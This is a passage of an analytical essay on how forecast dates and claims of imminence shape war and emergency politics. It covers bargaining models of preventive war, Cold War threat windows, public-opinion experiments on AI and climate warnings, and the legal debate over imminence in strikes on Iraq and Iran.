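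War is worth more than peace when 0.5 > 1 − 0.7δ, or when δ is above about 0.71. An impatient state with δ = 0.5 gets 1.0 from war and up to 1.3 from peace, so it keeps the peace. A patient state with δ = 0.9 gets 5.0 from war and at most 3.7 from peace, so its longer horizon makes war attractive.

Both states would do better by splitting the province 60:40 forever. The first would get 0.6 per period instead of 0.5, and the rival 0.4 instead of 0.3. But the first state knows in advance that nothing will force the rival to keep the bargain once power has shifted.

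A rapid decline in power is much more dangerous than a slow one of the same size, because a government needs less patience to meet the threshold of 0.71. If power shifts within a year, the threshold corresponds to a discount rate of 40 per cent a year, and almost any government is more patient than that. If the shift takes ten years, it corresponds to about 3.4 per cent a year, and many governments probably aren't that patient.

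Fearon states the condition for war more generally as δp₂ − p₁ > C(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning before and after the shift, and C is the declining state's total losses from war. As δ approaches 1, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, and even a war with heavy losses can seem worthwhile.

The example also assumes that the rising state can dictate terms later. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, uses a model in which the declining state makes the offers, and finds that patient states fight only if the shift in power is larger than what they would save by avoiding war. In the example, the rival could expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 per period from a later war. The declining state could therefore offer it 0.5 and keep the other 0.5, which is as much as it would get by fighting now. War would then never leave it better off, however patient it is.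 If its chance of winning fell to 0.3 instead of 0.4, it could keep only 0.4, and it would again be better off fighting now for any δ above about 0.83. The risk of war therefore depends on bargaining power as well as patience, and leaders who expect a rival to dictate terms have more reason to fight.

Both states in this model know how strong they are and what the other wants. Fearon says the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an attack. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but control of so much oil would have given it leverage over a country that depended on imports.

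A declining position is hard to securitise. "We shall have to accept worse terms in ten years" is a poor argument for suspending the rules, because worse terms do not threaten survival. A leader who expects such a decline therefore has a motive to tell the public that the rival is preparing an attack. The private reasoning and the public warning may then refer to different dates and even to different dangers.

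Fearon's most detailed example is Germany in 1914. German leaders accepted a serious risk of war partly because they feared the growth of Russian military power. In principle, Russia could have promised to restrain itself in the Balkans, where its ambitions threatened Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. But Germany could not have relied on that promise, because a stronger Russia would have been tempted to press its advantage, and Austria would have had to give way. German leaders also seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. Fearon concludes that preventive reasoning made them more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself.

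A concession can also shift power towards the state that receives it. In 1939 Stalin wanted some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he apparently thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Both sides might have preferred a limited transfer of territory to war if Stalin could have committed himself to demanding nothing further. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the same argument to a race between states to build superintelligence, where the shift in power could be very large.

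A rising state can ease its rivals' fear of a closing window by giving up some of its new strength. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make compensating gains. A modern equivalent would be a verified limit on weapons. Such a limit makes the shift in power smaller, so neither side has to trust the other's intentions.

### 1954, the "year of maximum danger"

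The United States had reason to fear a closing window after August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb and ended the American monopoly. In April 1950 a group of officials led by Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, sent President Truman a secret paper, NSC-68. NSC-68 estimated that the Soviet Union would have 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954 and could then seriously damage the United States in a surprise attack, unless the United States built better defences than it had planned.

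Officials came to call 1954 the year of maximum danger because of what the Soviet Union would be capable of by then. NSC-68 did not forecast a Soviet attack that year, but planners treated 1954 as the deadline for finishing rearmament.

Truman did not approve the programme at first and asked what it would cost. The administration had been planning to spend about $13.5 billion on defence in the coming year. In June 1950, North Korea invaded the South. Truman approved the paper's conclusions in September, and the defence budget for the year eventually came to about $48 billion. After China entered the war, planners brought the date forward from 1954 to 1952. In December Truman declared a national emergency, which stayed legally in force until 1978.

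NSC-68's forecast about 1954 gave officials a plan and a target, but the money came after an invasion, and the formal emergency came after a military defeat. The document's only audience was Truman and his advisers, and it remained secret until 1975. The budget more than tripled, and the date alone seems very unlikely to have caused that.

The forecast of 200 Soviet bombs in 1954 was fairly close, as later estimates put the stockpile at around 150. But the United States then had about 1,700, and most Soviet bombers could have reached American cities only on one-way flights. The year passed without an attack, though Nitze's supporters could argue that rearmament had deterred one. Eisenhower, who became president in 1953, thought that planning for a particular year was a mistake. He preferred a level of defence that the country could afford indefinitely.

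In 1950 the United States also came close to the conditions in Fearon's model. It was much stronger than its rival, expected to lose that advantage within a few years, and did not trust any agreement to preserve it. Some Americans argued for preventive war. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said publicly that the country should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the administration disowned the speech. NSC-68 discussed a deliberate attack and rejected it as morally repugnant to many Americans and unlikely to force the Soviet Union to surrender. The Soviet army could also have overrun much of Western Europe in response. With costs that high, the model does not predict war, but it does not account for the moral objection.

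### The missile gap

The evidence for the next window was weaker. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead between continents. A month later the Gaither committee, which Eisenhower had appointed, warned that Soviet missiles might be able to destroy American bombers on the ground by 1959. Official intelligence estimates in 1958 allowed for as many as 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles in the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy, then a senator, spoke of a coming "gap" during which the Soviet Union might be tempted to attack, and made it an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

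Eisenhower doubted it, partly because of photographs from secret U-2 flights, which he could not show the public. He increased spending on missiles, but by much less than the committee wanted. By September 1961, using pictures from the first spy satellites, intelligence analysts had cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The United States already had more missiles than that, and many more bombers.

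The United States continued its missile build-up even after the missile gap, the reason voters had heard for it, turned out not to exist. Kennedy had asked Congress for more missiles in the spring of 1961, and by the late 1960s the country had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos and 656 Polaris missiles on submarines. The false forecast can't account for all of this increase. The air force had wanted far more Minutemen than it got, and the 1961 Berlin crisis would probably have raised spending anyway.

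Eisenhower's position illustrates a general problem with secret evidence. People who were free to speak warned the public of a threat by a particular date, while the best evidence against the warning was classified.

### The "window of vulnerability"

In the 1970s the Soviet Union deployed a new generation of large missiles, each carrying several warheads. The largest, which NATO called the SS-18, could carry ten. With 308 of them, the Soviet Union would have about 3,000 warheads to aim at just over 1,000 American missile silos, enough to send two to each with many left over. If the warheads were accurate enough, a surprise attack could destroy most American land-based missiles. Critics of arms control, again including Nitze, warned that the United States would be vulnerable to such an attack from the early 1980s until it had new weapons in place.

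Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Vulnerabilities* (1981) describes how quickly analysts turned this Western "window of vulnerability" into a Soviet "window of opportunity", expected to last through much of the decade. Former secretary of state Henry Kissinger supported the idea and spoke of five to seven dangerous years. Going from vulnerability to opportunity is a large step, because even a perfect attack on the silos would have left the American submarines at sea, which carried more warheads than the land-based missiles.

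American defence spending rose from about $134 billion in 1980 to about $253 billion in 1985, before allowing for inflation. Ronald Reagan, who had campaigned on the window of vulnerability, revived a cancelled bomber and went ahead with a large new missile, the MX. Jimmy Carter had planned to move 200 MX missiles around thousands of shelters in Nevada and Utah, so that the Soviet Union would not know where to aim. Reagan dropped that scheme, and the air force eventually put 50 of the missiles in existing Minuteman silos, which were supposed to be vulnerable. In 1983 a commission that Reagan had appointed supported this arrangement and pointed out how hard it would be to destroy silos, bombers and submarines all at once. The decision to put the newest missile in those silos is hard to explain if leaders really believed that the silos could be destroyed at any time.

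In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig (2008) used Soviet documents to re-examine whether the window had existed. According to Podvig, the sense of vulnerability did much to cause the American build-up and worsen relations with the Soviet Union. The documents show that American intelligence had overestimated both the accuracy of Soviet missiles and the strength of Soviet silos. The Soviet Union did not have the capability to destroy America's land-based missiles in a first strike, and Podvig found no sign that it had been trying to fight and win a nuclear war that way.

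Soviet officers had meanwhile drawn a similar conclusion about the Americans. In interviews published in the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, former officials recalled that satellite photographs showed American silos were poorly protected and close together. The same weakness frightened Americans, but the Soviet high command reasoned that missiles unable to survive an attack must be meant for a first strike. A warning that one's own forces will be vulnerable by a certain date can make the other side's planners more nervous, and so increase the danger it describes.

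### Do states jump through windows?

Neither side started a war in any of these cases. In *Windows of Opportunity* (1984), written during the argument over the Soviet missiles, Richard Ned Lebow doubted that states often go to war to exploit such windows. Germany's best chance came in 1905, when Russia had just lost a war to Japan and was in revolution, but Germany did not attack. It went to war nine years later, when Russia had recovered and the odds were much worse. The United States also did not use its nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union.

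Lebow's doubt is hard to dismiss, because people who study preventive war usually start with wars and then look for a window that preceded them. Measuring how much windows matter would require counting all the occasions when a state expected to decline and seeing how many led to war. The share would probably be small. That would be consistent with Fearon's and Powell's models, in which a state fights only when the shift in power is large and fast relative to the losses expected from war. But it would mean that a leader who says "now or never" is usually describing a situation in which earlier leaders chose not to fight and avoided disaster.

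David Edelstein's *Over the Horizon* (2017) offers a reason for the restraint. Established great powers face what he calls a "now or later" dilemma in dealing with rising ones. They can confront the newcomer now, while it is weak, or wait until its intentions are clearer but it is harder to confront. Edelstein argues that they often wait, because they have more pressing rivals elsewhere and gain from trade with the newcomer in the meantime. The rising state usually focuses on the long term and avoids provoking anyone until it is stronger. Britain's acceptance of American power in the late nineteenth century, when Britain had other rivals nearer home, fits this pattern.

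In both Edelstein's account and the worked example, short horizons favour peace between a declining state and a rising one, but the two differ in what leaders know. In the example, the declining state is certain that its chance of winning will fall from 0.6 to 0.4. Edelstein's leaders do not know whether the rising state will keep growing or what it will want, which gives them a reason to wait even if they are patient. Dvir adds that people with long horizons may consider more options before they choose, because they want the best eventual outcome and know how uncertain it is. Patience could then lead to more bargaining as easily as to an early war.

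This also suggests why Nitze and others attached a year to their warnings about Soviet strength. If leaders tend to put off dealing with a growing rival, a date such as 1954 gives them a reason to stop waiting that an undated warning does not. The weakness in Edelstein's argument is that time horizons are hard to observe. A researcher who infers a short horizon from a government's cooperation, and then explains the cooperation by the short horizon, is reasoning in a circle. Researchers can avoid this by using budgets, staff papers and intelligence estimates written before the government's decision to see how far ahead officials were planning.

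## What experiments show about near dates and public support

Researchers can seldom run experiments on heads of government, but they can give members of the public different dates for the same danger and compare their answers. These experiments test the assumption that people will support action once they realise how close a danger is. Some evidence supports this assumption. *Climate Change From a Distance* cites several studies in which people who saw climate change as more remote were less concerned about it, and a recent review, *Cognition in Climate Change*, still counts perceived distance among the main barriers to action. But this kind of correlation could arise because worry makes a danger seem closer. Someone who already worries about floods may notice more of them and so judge them to be near.

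"Support" can also mean several things. A person who reads a warning may come to believe that the harm is likely or close, worry about it, favour an ordinary policy against it, or accept exceptional measures. Any of these can occur without the next. A nurse two years from retirement may believe that machines will soon do most nursing and not worry about it, while a worried accountant may decide to retrain and ask nothing of the government. Securitisation requires people to accept exceptional measures, the response that experiments have measured least.

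### One danger with three dates

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran an experiment that mainly varied the date of a forecast. They randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to replace workers in many occupations, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. The date given was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The control group read nothing about timing. Participants then estimated when machines would take over their own jobs and other people's, rated their worry about losing work, and gave their views on several policies, including limits on automation, money for retraining and a universal basic income, which is a regular payment to everyone.

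Moving the forecast date closer, for example from 2060 to 2026, generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for any of these three policies, according to the abstract reproduced in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). When Menon and Zhang combined the three dated groups and compared them with the control group, they found that people who had read a forecast were somewhat more concerned about unemployment caused by technology, but their policy preferences were no different.

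A news article from Menon's university, UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), gives conflicting accounts of which date raised worry. One passage reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, while another reports that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry. The first account is hard to reconcile with the abstract, and the second is compatible with it but easy to misread. Even if only the 2060 group differs significantly from the control group, the 2060 and 2026 groups may be almost identical, with one just above the threshold for significance and the other just below. That result therefore wouldn't show that distant dates frighten people more than near ones.

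The null result makes a large effect of the date unlikely, but the sample was too small to rule out a small one. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and a comparison between two of them had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 standard deviations. It could easily have missed an effect of 0.08, the size that the 78 laboratories found for temporal distance on abstract thinking. The combined comparison could detect a slightly smaller difference (about 0.13), which may partly explain why it showed an effect on concern.

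Menon and Zhang suggest that the 2060 forecast may have seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. This is plausible, but there is some evidence against it. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports that the median forecast among Americans in 2023 put artificial general intelligence only two years away. People who expected that would hardly have found 2026 absurd. But *Public opinion on AI safety*, which draws on the same series of surveys, gives a median of five years for "human-level AI", which many researchers would consider much the same thing. Other surveys have found the public expecting general intelligence more than twenty years from now. Answers that vary this much are a poor guide to what people would find credible. Someone can also expect very capable AI by 2026 without expecting hospitals to have replaced their nurses by then. The experiment did not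 test how credible participants found the forecasts, so the explanation remains a guess.

The null result on policy is also hard to interpret because, according to UC Merced, the shorter timelines did not meaningfully change when participants expected the job losses to occur. If the warning did not change their expectations, the experiment cannot show what people who did expect to be out of work in two years would want from the government. It mainly shows that a short text about experts' forecasts is a weak way to convince people.

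Information about personal risk may work better than a date. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh told American workers how likely people in their own occupation were to lose their jobs to automation, and this changed how much taxation and government handouts they wanted. The effect came mostly from workers who learned that the risk was higher than they had thought, as one would expect if beliefs matter. It would be useful to break down the effects of dates by prior expectations in the same way. However, an earlier paper by Zhang is subtitled "Threat of Automation Does Not Change Policy Preferences", so even the effect of the threat itself is in dispute.

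### Jobs, children and extinction

Some people who want stricter rules on AI have concluded that they should talk less about extinction and more about harms close to everyday life. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) bases this advice on a test of 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The test used three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. This method, known as maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose between messages that they might otherwise all rate highly.

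Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, which were the most consistent. Messages about existential risk did worst overall. They ranked last or second-last for most groups, but fourth out of six themes among 18- to 24-year-olds.

This result does not establish that near dangers mobilise people and distant ones do not, because the themes differ in much more than their dates. Losing a job is familiar and happens to individuals, whereas human extinction is unprecedented and would happen to everyone. Trippenbach and colleagues describe existential risk as a diffuse or long-term threat, but some of the best-known warnings about AI put extinction within a few years. Isolating the effect of time would require testing the same message about extinction with different dates.

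The method also only ranks messages against each other, with no control group, so a low score does not show that a message has no effect or puts people off, and the top message might still persuade hardly anyone to write to a politician. The researchers' focus groups give some reason to suspect this. Participants cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the risk to political action, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. The paper comes from people at organisations that want to mobilise the public, including the Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations, and they are more open about this aim than advocacy researchers often are. Their advice to lead with jobs and children is reasonable if the aim is to get attention. The test did not address whether people who care about chatbots and children will go on to support measures against a loss of control over AI.

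Others have the opposite worry, that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Some participants read five news items about existential risks, some read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, some read about benefits, and a control group read none. In the first experiment, participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the second, they rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be. In the third, they gave all three ratings.

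Existential warnings raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent fall in concern about present harms, and participants still rated these as more likely than existential ones. One result, from the second experiment, suggested that the warnings might distract people from present harms. They lowered the rated impact of those harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the effect narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment did not replicate it, and its estimate was 0.11 points in the other direction.

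This is good evidence that people do not have a fixed amount of concern to divide between dangers. It is weaker evidence about politics, because a respondent can rate two dangers highly, while a legislative committee with time for one bill has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi also collected data on petitions and support for AI policies, but the results in the article concern what people believe about AI's effects.

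### Bringing climate change closer

Climate researchers have studied perceived distance for much longer. A systematic review by van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023), *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, found little evidence that it is a major obstacle to climate action. Opinion polls show that most people already think climate change is happening now and nearby. People who see it as more distant do not necessarily do less about it, and attempts to make it seem closer do not reliably lead to more action. A campaign to persuade people that a danger is present can achieve little if most of them already believe it.

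The best evidence on the other side comes from an experiment described in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024). Between July 2022 and July 2023, researchers tested 11 expert-proposed interventions on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries (*The International Climate Psychology Collaboration*). Reducing psychological distance strengthened belief in climate change as a threat more than any other intervention did. *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging* cites this result as a reason to keep using the approach.

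The exercise that reduced distance raised belief by only about 2 per cent. It brought climate change closer in place as well as in time, so even this small effect may not come from the date. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised policy support the most, by between 2 and 3 per cent. *Enhancing climate resilience* describes this as reducing social distance, but the letter also directs attention further into the future, to the world somebody else will live in decades from now. None of the 11 interventions increased the effort people put into a task that paid for planting trees, and several reduced it.

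Making a threat feel near may change behaviour only when combined with another message. *The Psychological Distance and Climate Change* describes an experiment by Soliman and colleagues in which people's green intentions and later self-reported behaviour increased when the consequences were made to feel close in time and people were also told about social norms. Neither message encouraged greener behaviour on its own. One possible reason is that a close danger gives people a motive to act, while a norm suggests that others will act too, and a single household achieves very little alone. But self-reports of virtuous behaviour are not very reliable, and the result needs to be replicated.

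*"Proximising" climate change reconsidered* questions whether construal level theory implies that nearness motivates people. It reads the theory as predicting that nearness changes how people make decisions, but not how willing they are to act. If that reading is right, many campaigns have relied on the theory for a prediction it does not make. The theory has also done badly in replications.

Activists and news organisations have also tried to convey urgency by replacing "climate change" with "climate emergency" or "climate crisis". Feldman and Hart (2021), in *Upping the ante?*, compared the three terms in an experiment with 2,333 participants, using news stories in the form of tweets about the effects of climate change, action against it, or both. According to Axios' *What moves the climate communications needle* (2021), the choice of term made no difference to fear, hope, belief that collective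 action could work, support for policies or intended political action. "Emergency" slightly reduced how credible and newsworthy people found the story.

The subject of the story mattered more than the label. According to the New Statesman (2021), stories about the effects of climate change increased fear and weakened the belief that anything could be done. That makes it harder to argue for exceptional measures.

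We can learn little from these experiments about the effect of declaring an emergency repeatedly for years. By 2021 most participants had probably read about a climate crisis many times, so one more tweet was unlikely to add much. Repetition might slowly build support, or it might make people stop paying attention. Goods, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, finds that people with an apocalyptic outlook are less motivated to vote or take part in politics in other ways. It is unclear whether the outlook reduces their motivation, since people who have given up on politics have good reason to be gloomy about the future.

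### Fear and the offer of a remedy

Few researchers have run experiments on securitisation itself. *Incorporating Emotion into Securitisation Studies* (McGillen, 2021), a doctoral thesis at the University of Strathclyde, reports four such experiments. McGillen measured what he calls securitisation attitudes, meaning how serious people think a security threat is and how far they support a security response to it. He also measured fear at several moments to track how it rose and fell as people took in the message.

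McGillen compared messages that gave people high and low confidence in the proposed response, an idea he took from research on health warnings. A leaflet about smoking, for example, tends to work better if it also explains how to quit. The most effective securitising moves first aroused fear and then reduced it. When a message frightened people without relieving the fear enough, they were more likely to react defensively, by dismissing the message or feeling manipulated by it. They also perceived less of a threat and supported the response less.

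This fits Wæver's account rather well, since the assurance that action can still work seems to relieve the fear. McGillen's finding also suggests that a very near date could backfire. If people hear that catastrophe is a year away and think that any remedy would take ten, the date frightens them without reassuring them. A later date could then win more support, because it leaves time for the remedy. Neither McGillen nor Menon and Zhang tested this, but it is a possible alternative to the explanation that people found 2026 hard to believe.

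McGillen also tested whether reminders of death make people more receptive to securitising moves, and found no effect. He had expected one because of terror management theory, which holds that such reminders make people defend their existing worldview. Trippenbach and colleagues use the same theory to explain why warnings of extinction do badly, but they did not test that explanation, and McGillen's result gives some reason to doubt it. People may instead rank extinction low because they think it is unlikely.

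### What the experiments measured

The table shows which of the four responses each experiment covered. "Belief" includes any judgement about how likely, near or serious a harm is.

| Experiment | What varied | Belief | Worry or fear | Policy support | Exceptional measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menon and Zhang | Date of job losses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Golin and Rauh | Probability of job loss | Yes, before the information | Yes, before the information | Yes | No |
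| Trippenbach and colleagues | Theme of the message | No | No | Only which messages people found most compelling | No |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Type of news about AI | Yes | No | Collected, but not among the article's main results | No |
| Vlasceanu and colleagues | Eleven climate interventions | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Feldman and Hart | "Emergency", "crisis" or "change" | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| McGillen | Fear and confidence in the response | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a security response | Partly |

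The last column is nearly empty. A legislature can pass retraining, a basic income or a carbon tax in the normal way. It can also pass a ban on AI smarter than humans, which 63 per cent of Americans supported in the survey behind *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*. McGillen's experiments come closest to filling that column, but a security response is not necessarily exceptional by Floyd's standard.

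A more useful experiment would vary the date of the harm separately from the time left to act. Some participants would read that a danger is 3 years away and others that it is 20, and within each group the remedy would take either a few months or almost the whole period. Researchers would ask whether participants believed the dates, and then whether they would let the government act without the usual vote or court hearing. If the theory behind "now, or it will be too late" is right, their answers to the second question should depend more on the time left to act than on the date of the harm. Detecting an effect as small as 0.08 standard deviations would take about 2,450 people per group, so four groups would need nearly 10,000 people, which is fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

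### Why officials may respond differently

Even a perfect experiment on the public would not show how ministers, legislators and generals react to a date. Officials get their warnings over months, from staff who can answer questions, and sometimes with secret evidence, whereas a survey participant reads a single paragraph. Officials can also act on the danger, and McGillen's findings suggest that this should make them less likely to respond to fear by dismissing the message. They may also be blamed if they ignore a warning that turns out to be right.

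A date is also more useful to officials than to voters, who have no government budget to plan around it. NSC-68's estimate for 1954, for example, gave planners a target for finishing rearmament. But other differences between officials and the public could make officials less responsive. Many officials expect to leave office before a distant harm arrives, and they hear far more warnings than most people do, including some about harms that never happened.

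Researchers have to study officials directly to learn what they think. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of local policymakers from 2022 and 2023. Such surveys can show what officials expect from AI, but local officials do not decide on national emergencies, and researchers would have to vary a date to measure its effect. *Risk? Crisis? Emergency?*, a review of climate emergency framing, finds no simple answer to whether the framing helps policy, because political actors respond according to their own perceptions, interests and values. Some will see no emergency, or only a risk to manage. Others will treat the emergency as a threat, or as an opportunity to get something else they want.

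Public opinion still matters to officials who face elections, but how much depends on the issue. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that when the public gives an issue low priority, elites and institutions largely determine policy. In their surveys in five countries, people ranked AI well below war, climate change and unemployment. A warning could therefore change policy by persuading a few dozen people in government, even if it didn't move the public.

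Governments can take exceptional measures even when the public is divided. In January 2019 Donald Trump told Americans in a televised address that thousands more people would die "if we don't act right now" on the Mexican border. In a poll that McGillen cites, 51 per cent agreed that there was a growing security crisis, while 49 per cent thought the crisis was mainly manufactured. In the same poll, 49 per cent wanted a new barrier and 51 per cent did not. Congress refused most of the money for the barrier, but Trump declared a national emergency, using a power that a 1976 law already gave him.

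## Claims that an attack is imminent

A government that calls an attack imminent is making a legal claim as well as a political one. Many governments accept that a state may strike first if it is about to be attacked, but a grave and growing danger does not by itself give any state the right to use force.

### Why imminence has legal force

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against one another. The Security Council can authorise exceptions, and Article 51 preserves the "inherent" right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A state that relies on Article 51 must report to the Council immediately, so governments that have just gone to war usually send the Council a letter explaining why.

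Read literally, Article 51 allows a state to use force in self-defence only after it has been attacked. The United States and many other governments argue that because the article calls self-defence an "inherent" right, the right must keep the scope it had before 1945. They base that scope on the *Caroline* incident. In December 1837, rebels against British rule in Canada were using the *Caroline*, an American steamboat, to carry supplies across the Niagara River. A British force crossed the river at night, set the boat on fire and sent it towards the falls. Daniel Webster, who became US secretary of state in 1841, demanded that Britain show a need to act that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The test is so strict partly because Webster expected Britain to fail it.

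Lawyers now give imminence two meanings, as D'Alessandra (2026) explains in *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force*. An attack is imminent on the temporal reading if it is on its way, and on the contextual reading if a state has reached its last window of opportunity to prevent it. The contextual reading therefore uses the action deadline as the test instead of the date of harm.

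The last chance to prevent an attack can come years before the attack itself. Suppose a hostile government is about to move its missile factory into a mountain that no bomb can reach. The last chance to destroy the factory may come next week, even if the government would not fire a missile for ten years, or ever. The temporal reading of imminence, which requires an attack to be about to happen, rules out a strike on the factory, but the contextual reading, which takes into account whether waiting would be too late, might allow one.

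Most lawyers also distinguish anticipating an attack from preventing a capability that someone may one day misuse. A fleet sailing towards a harbour with orders to bomb it is an attack under way, while a half-built reactor is such a capability. The contextual reading blurs this distinction because a capability can become impossible to destroy before anyone has planned to use it.

### From Osirak to Baghdad

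In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nearly finished Iraqi reactor outside Baghdad. The Israeli government said that the reactor would start operating within months, and that bombing it after that would spread radioactive material over the city. This was a reasonable claim about the deadline for action, but Israel did not claim that Iraq was about to attack.

The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's strike on the Iraqi reactor, with the United States voting in favour. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* quotes American objections that nobody had shown Iraq was planning an attack, and that the capacity to destroy another state was not enough to justify force. In the Council, the American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, gave the narrower reason that Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. On that reasoning, Israel might have been entitled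 to bomb the reactor if it had first tried harder to negotiate.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States moved towards the Israeli position. George W. Bush's National Security Strategy of September 2002 proposed to "adapt the concept of imminent threat" to enemies who hide their weapons and strike without warning. Under it, the United States would act even if it did not know when or where an attack would come. Bush called this pre-emption, but lawyers call much of it prevention.

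The public case for invading Iraq conveyed urgency but mostly avoided giving a date. In October 2002 Bush warned that final proof of the danger could come as a mushroom cloud, and said that Iraq could build a nuclear weapon in less than a year if it obtained enough highly enriched uranium. A British government dossier claimed that Iraq could use some of its chemical and biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. That figure was an estimate of launch time rather than a prediction of an attack, but it made the danger sound very close. In January 2003 Bush rejected the idea that the United States had to wait until the threat was imminent. Investigators later found that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons and had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991.

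In 2003 the United States argued that Iraq had broken the terms of a 1991 Security Council ceasefire resolution, and that this breach revived an earlier authorisation to use force. As Just Security points out, it did not claim a right of preventive self-defence. The warnings about mushroom clouds were meant for Congress and the public. They succeeded in Congress, where the House authorised the war in October 2002 by 296 votes to 133 and the Senate by 77 to 23.

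### What officials said about Iran

In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran for twelve days, and the United States joined in, striking Iran's main nuclear sites. Donald Trump said afterwards that the strikes had "obliterated" the nuclear programme. In January 2026 he threatened to attack again because the Iranian government was killing protesters in large numbers, but then turned to negotiations over Iran's nuclear work and missiles. On 28 February, two days after the third round of that month's talks, the United States and Israel attacked, killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in the opening strikes.

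In the video announcing the war, Trump promised to eliminate "imminent threats" and described Iranian missiles that "could soon reach the American homeland" (Miller Center transcript). He later said that the United States was doing this "not for now" but for the future, which is closer to the language of prevention.

American intelligence did not support the claim of "soon". The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated in *Golden Dome for America* (DIA, 2025) that Iran had no intercontinental missiles but could use its satellite-launch rockets to develop a militarily viable one by 2035 "should Tehran decide" to do so. The agency projected 60 missiles for that year. The intelligence agencies gave the same date in their annual assessment during the war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Missile threat to grow exponentially over the next decade*.

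The comparison between "soon" and 2035 is a little unfair to Trump, because a single missile would be frightening enough. Jeffrey Lewis, a missile expert, thought Iran would need at least two or three years to build one, according to *Trump's Case for War with Iran Faces Growing Scrutiny*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. Both forecasts start from a decision to build such missiles, which Iran does not seem to have made. Earlier forecasts were too pessimistic. In 1999 US intelligence agencies expected the United States to face an Iranian intercontinental missile, probably by 2015.

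Officials also described a more immediate danger. On the first day of the war, one told reporters that Iran might have attacked American forces in the region pre-emptively. Within about a day, according to the Hindustan Times article, the administration withdrew the suggestion that Iran would have done so unprovoked. On 2 March the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, gave a different account. He said there "absolutely was an imminent threat" because Israel was going to strike Iran and Iran would respond by attacking American forces, and that the United States would lose more people if it waited (ABC News, *Rubio says US struck Iran fearing it would retaliate for Israeli attack*, 2026).

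Rubio correctly predicted that Iran would retaliate, as it fired at American bases and several neighbouring countries, but his prediction is a weak justification for the American attack. In Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran*, the international lawyer Eliav Lieblich calls the argument "double preemption" and thinks it might conceivably work for a state uninvolved in the first strike. But the United States had planned that strike with Israel for months and supplied the intelligence used to kill Khamenei. A state that fears the response to an attack it is helping to prepare can stop helping or use its influence to prevent the attack, and the United States had a great deal of influence over Israel.

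The formal justification relied on Iran's past conduct. In the US Mission to the UN's *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026), Ambassador Michael Waltz told the Security Council that any analysis of imminence must take account of decades of Iranian conduct. He cited the 1979 seizure of the American embassy, bombings, militia attacks and the killing of Iranian civilians. The mission had made a similar argument about "more than four decades" after the strikes of June 2025.

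A government's record of attacks is relevant to whether it is likely to attack again, but cannot show when. If a hostile history were enough to make a threat imminent, the threat from Iran would have been imminent on nearly every day since 1979, and the word would no longer identify a particular time for using force.

On 21 April, the State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), by the department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, stated that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence". Rubinstein argued that the United States and Israel had already been at war with Iran, since June 2025 at the latest, and had merely resumed operations. Less than two months earlier, the official account had been that an attack was about to begin.

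### A week from a bomb?

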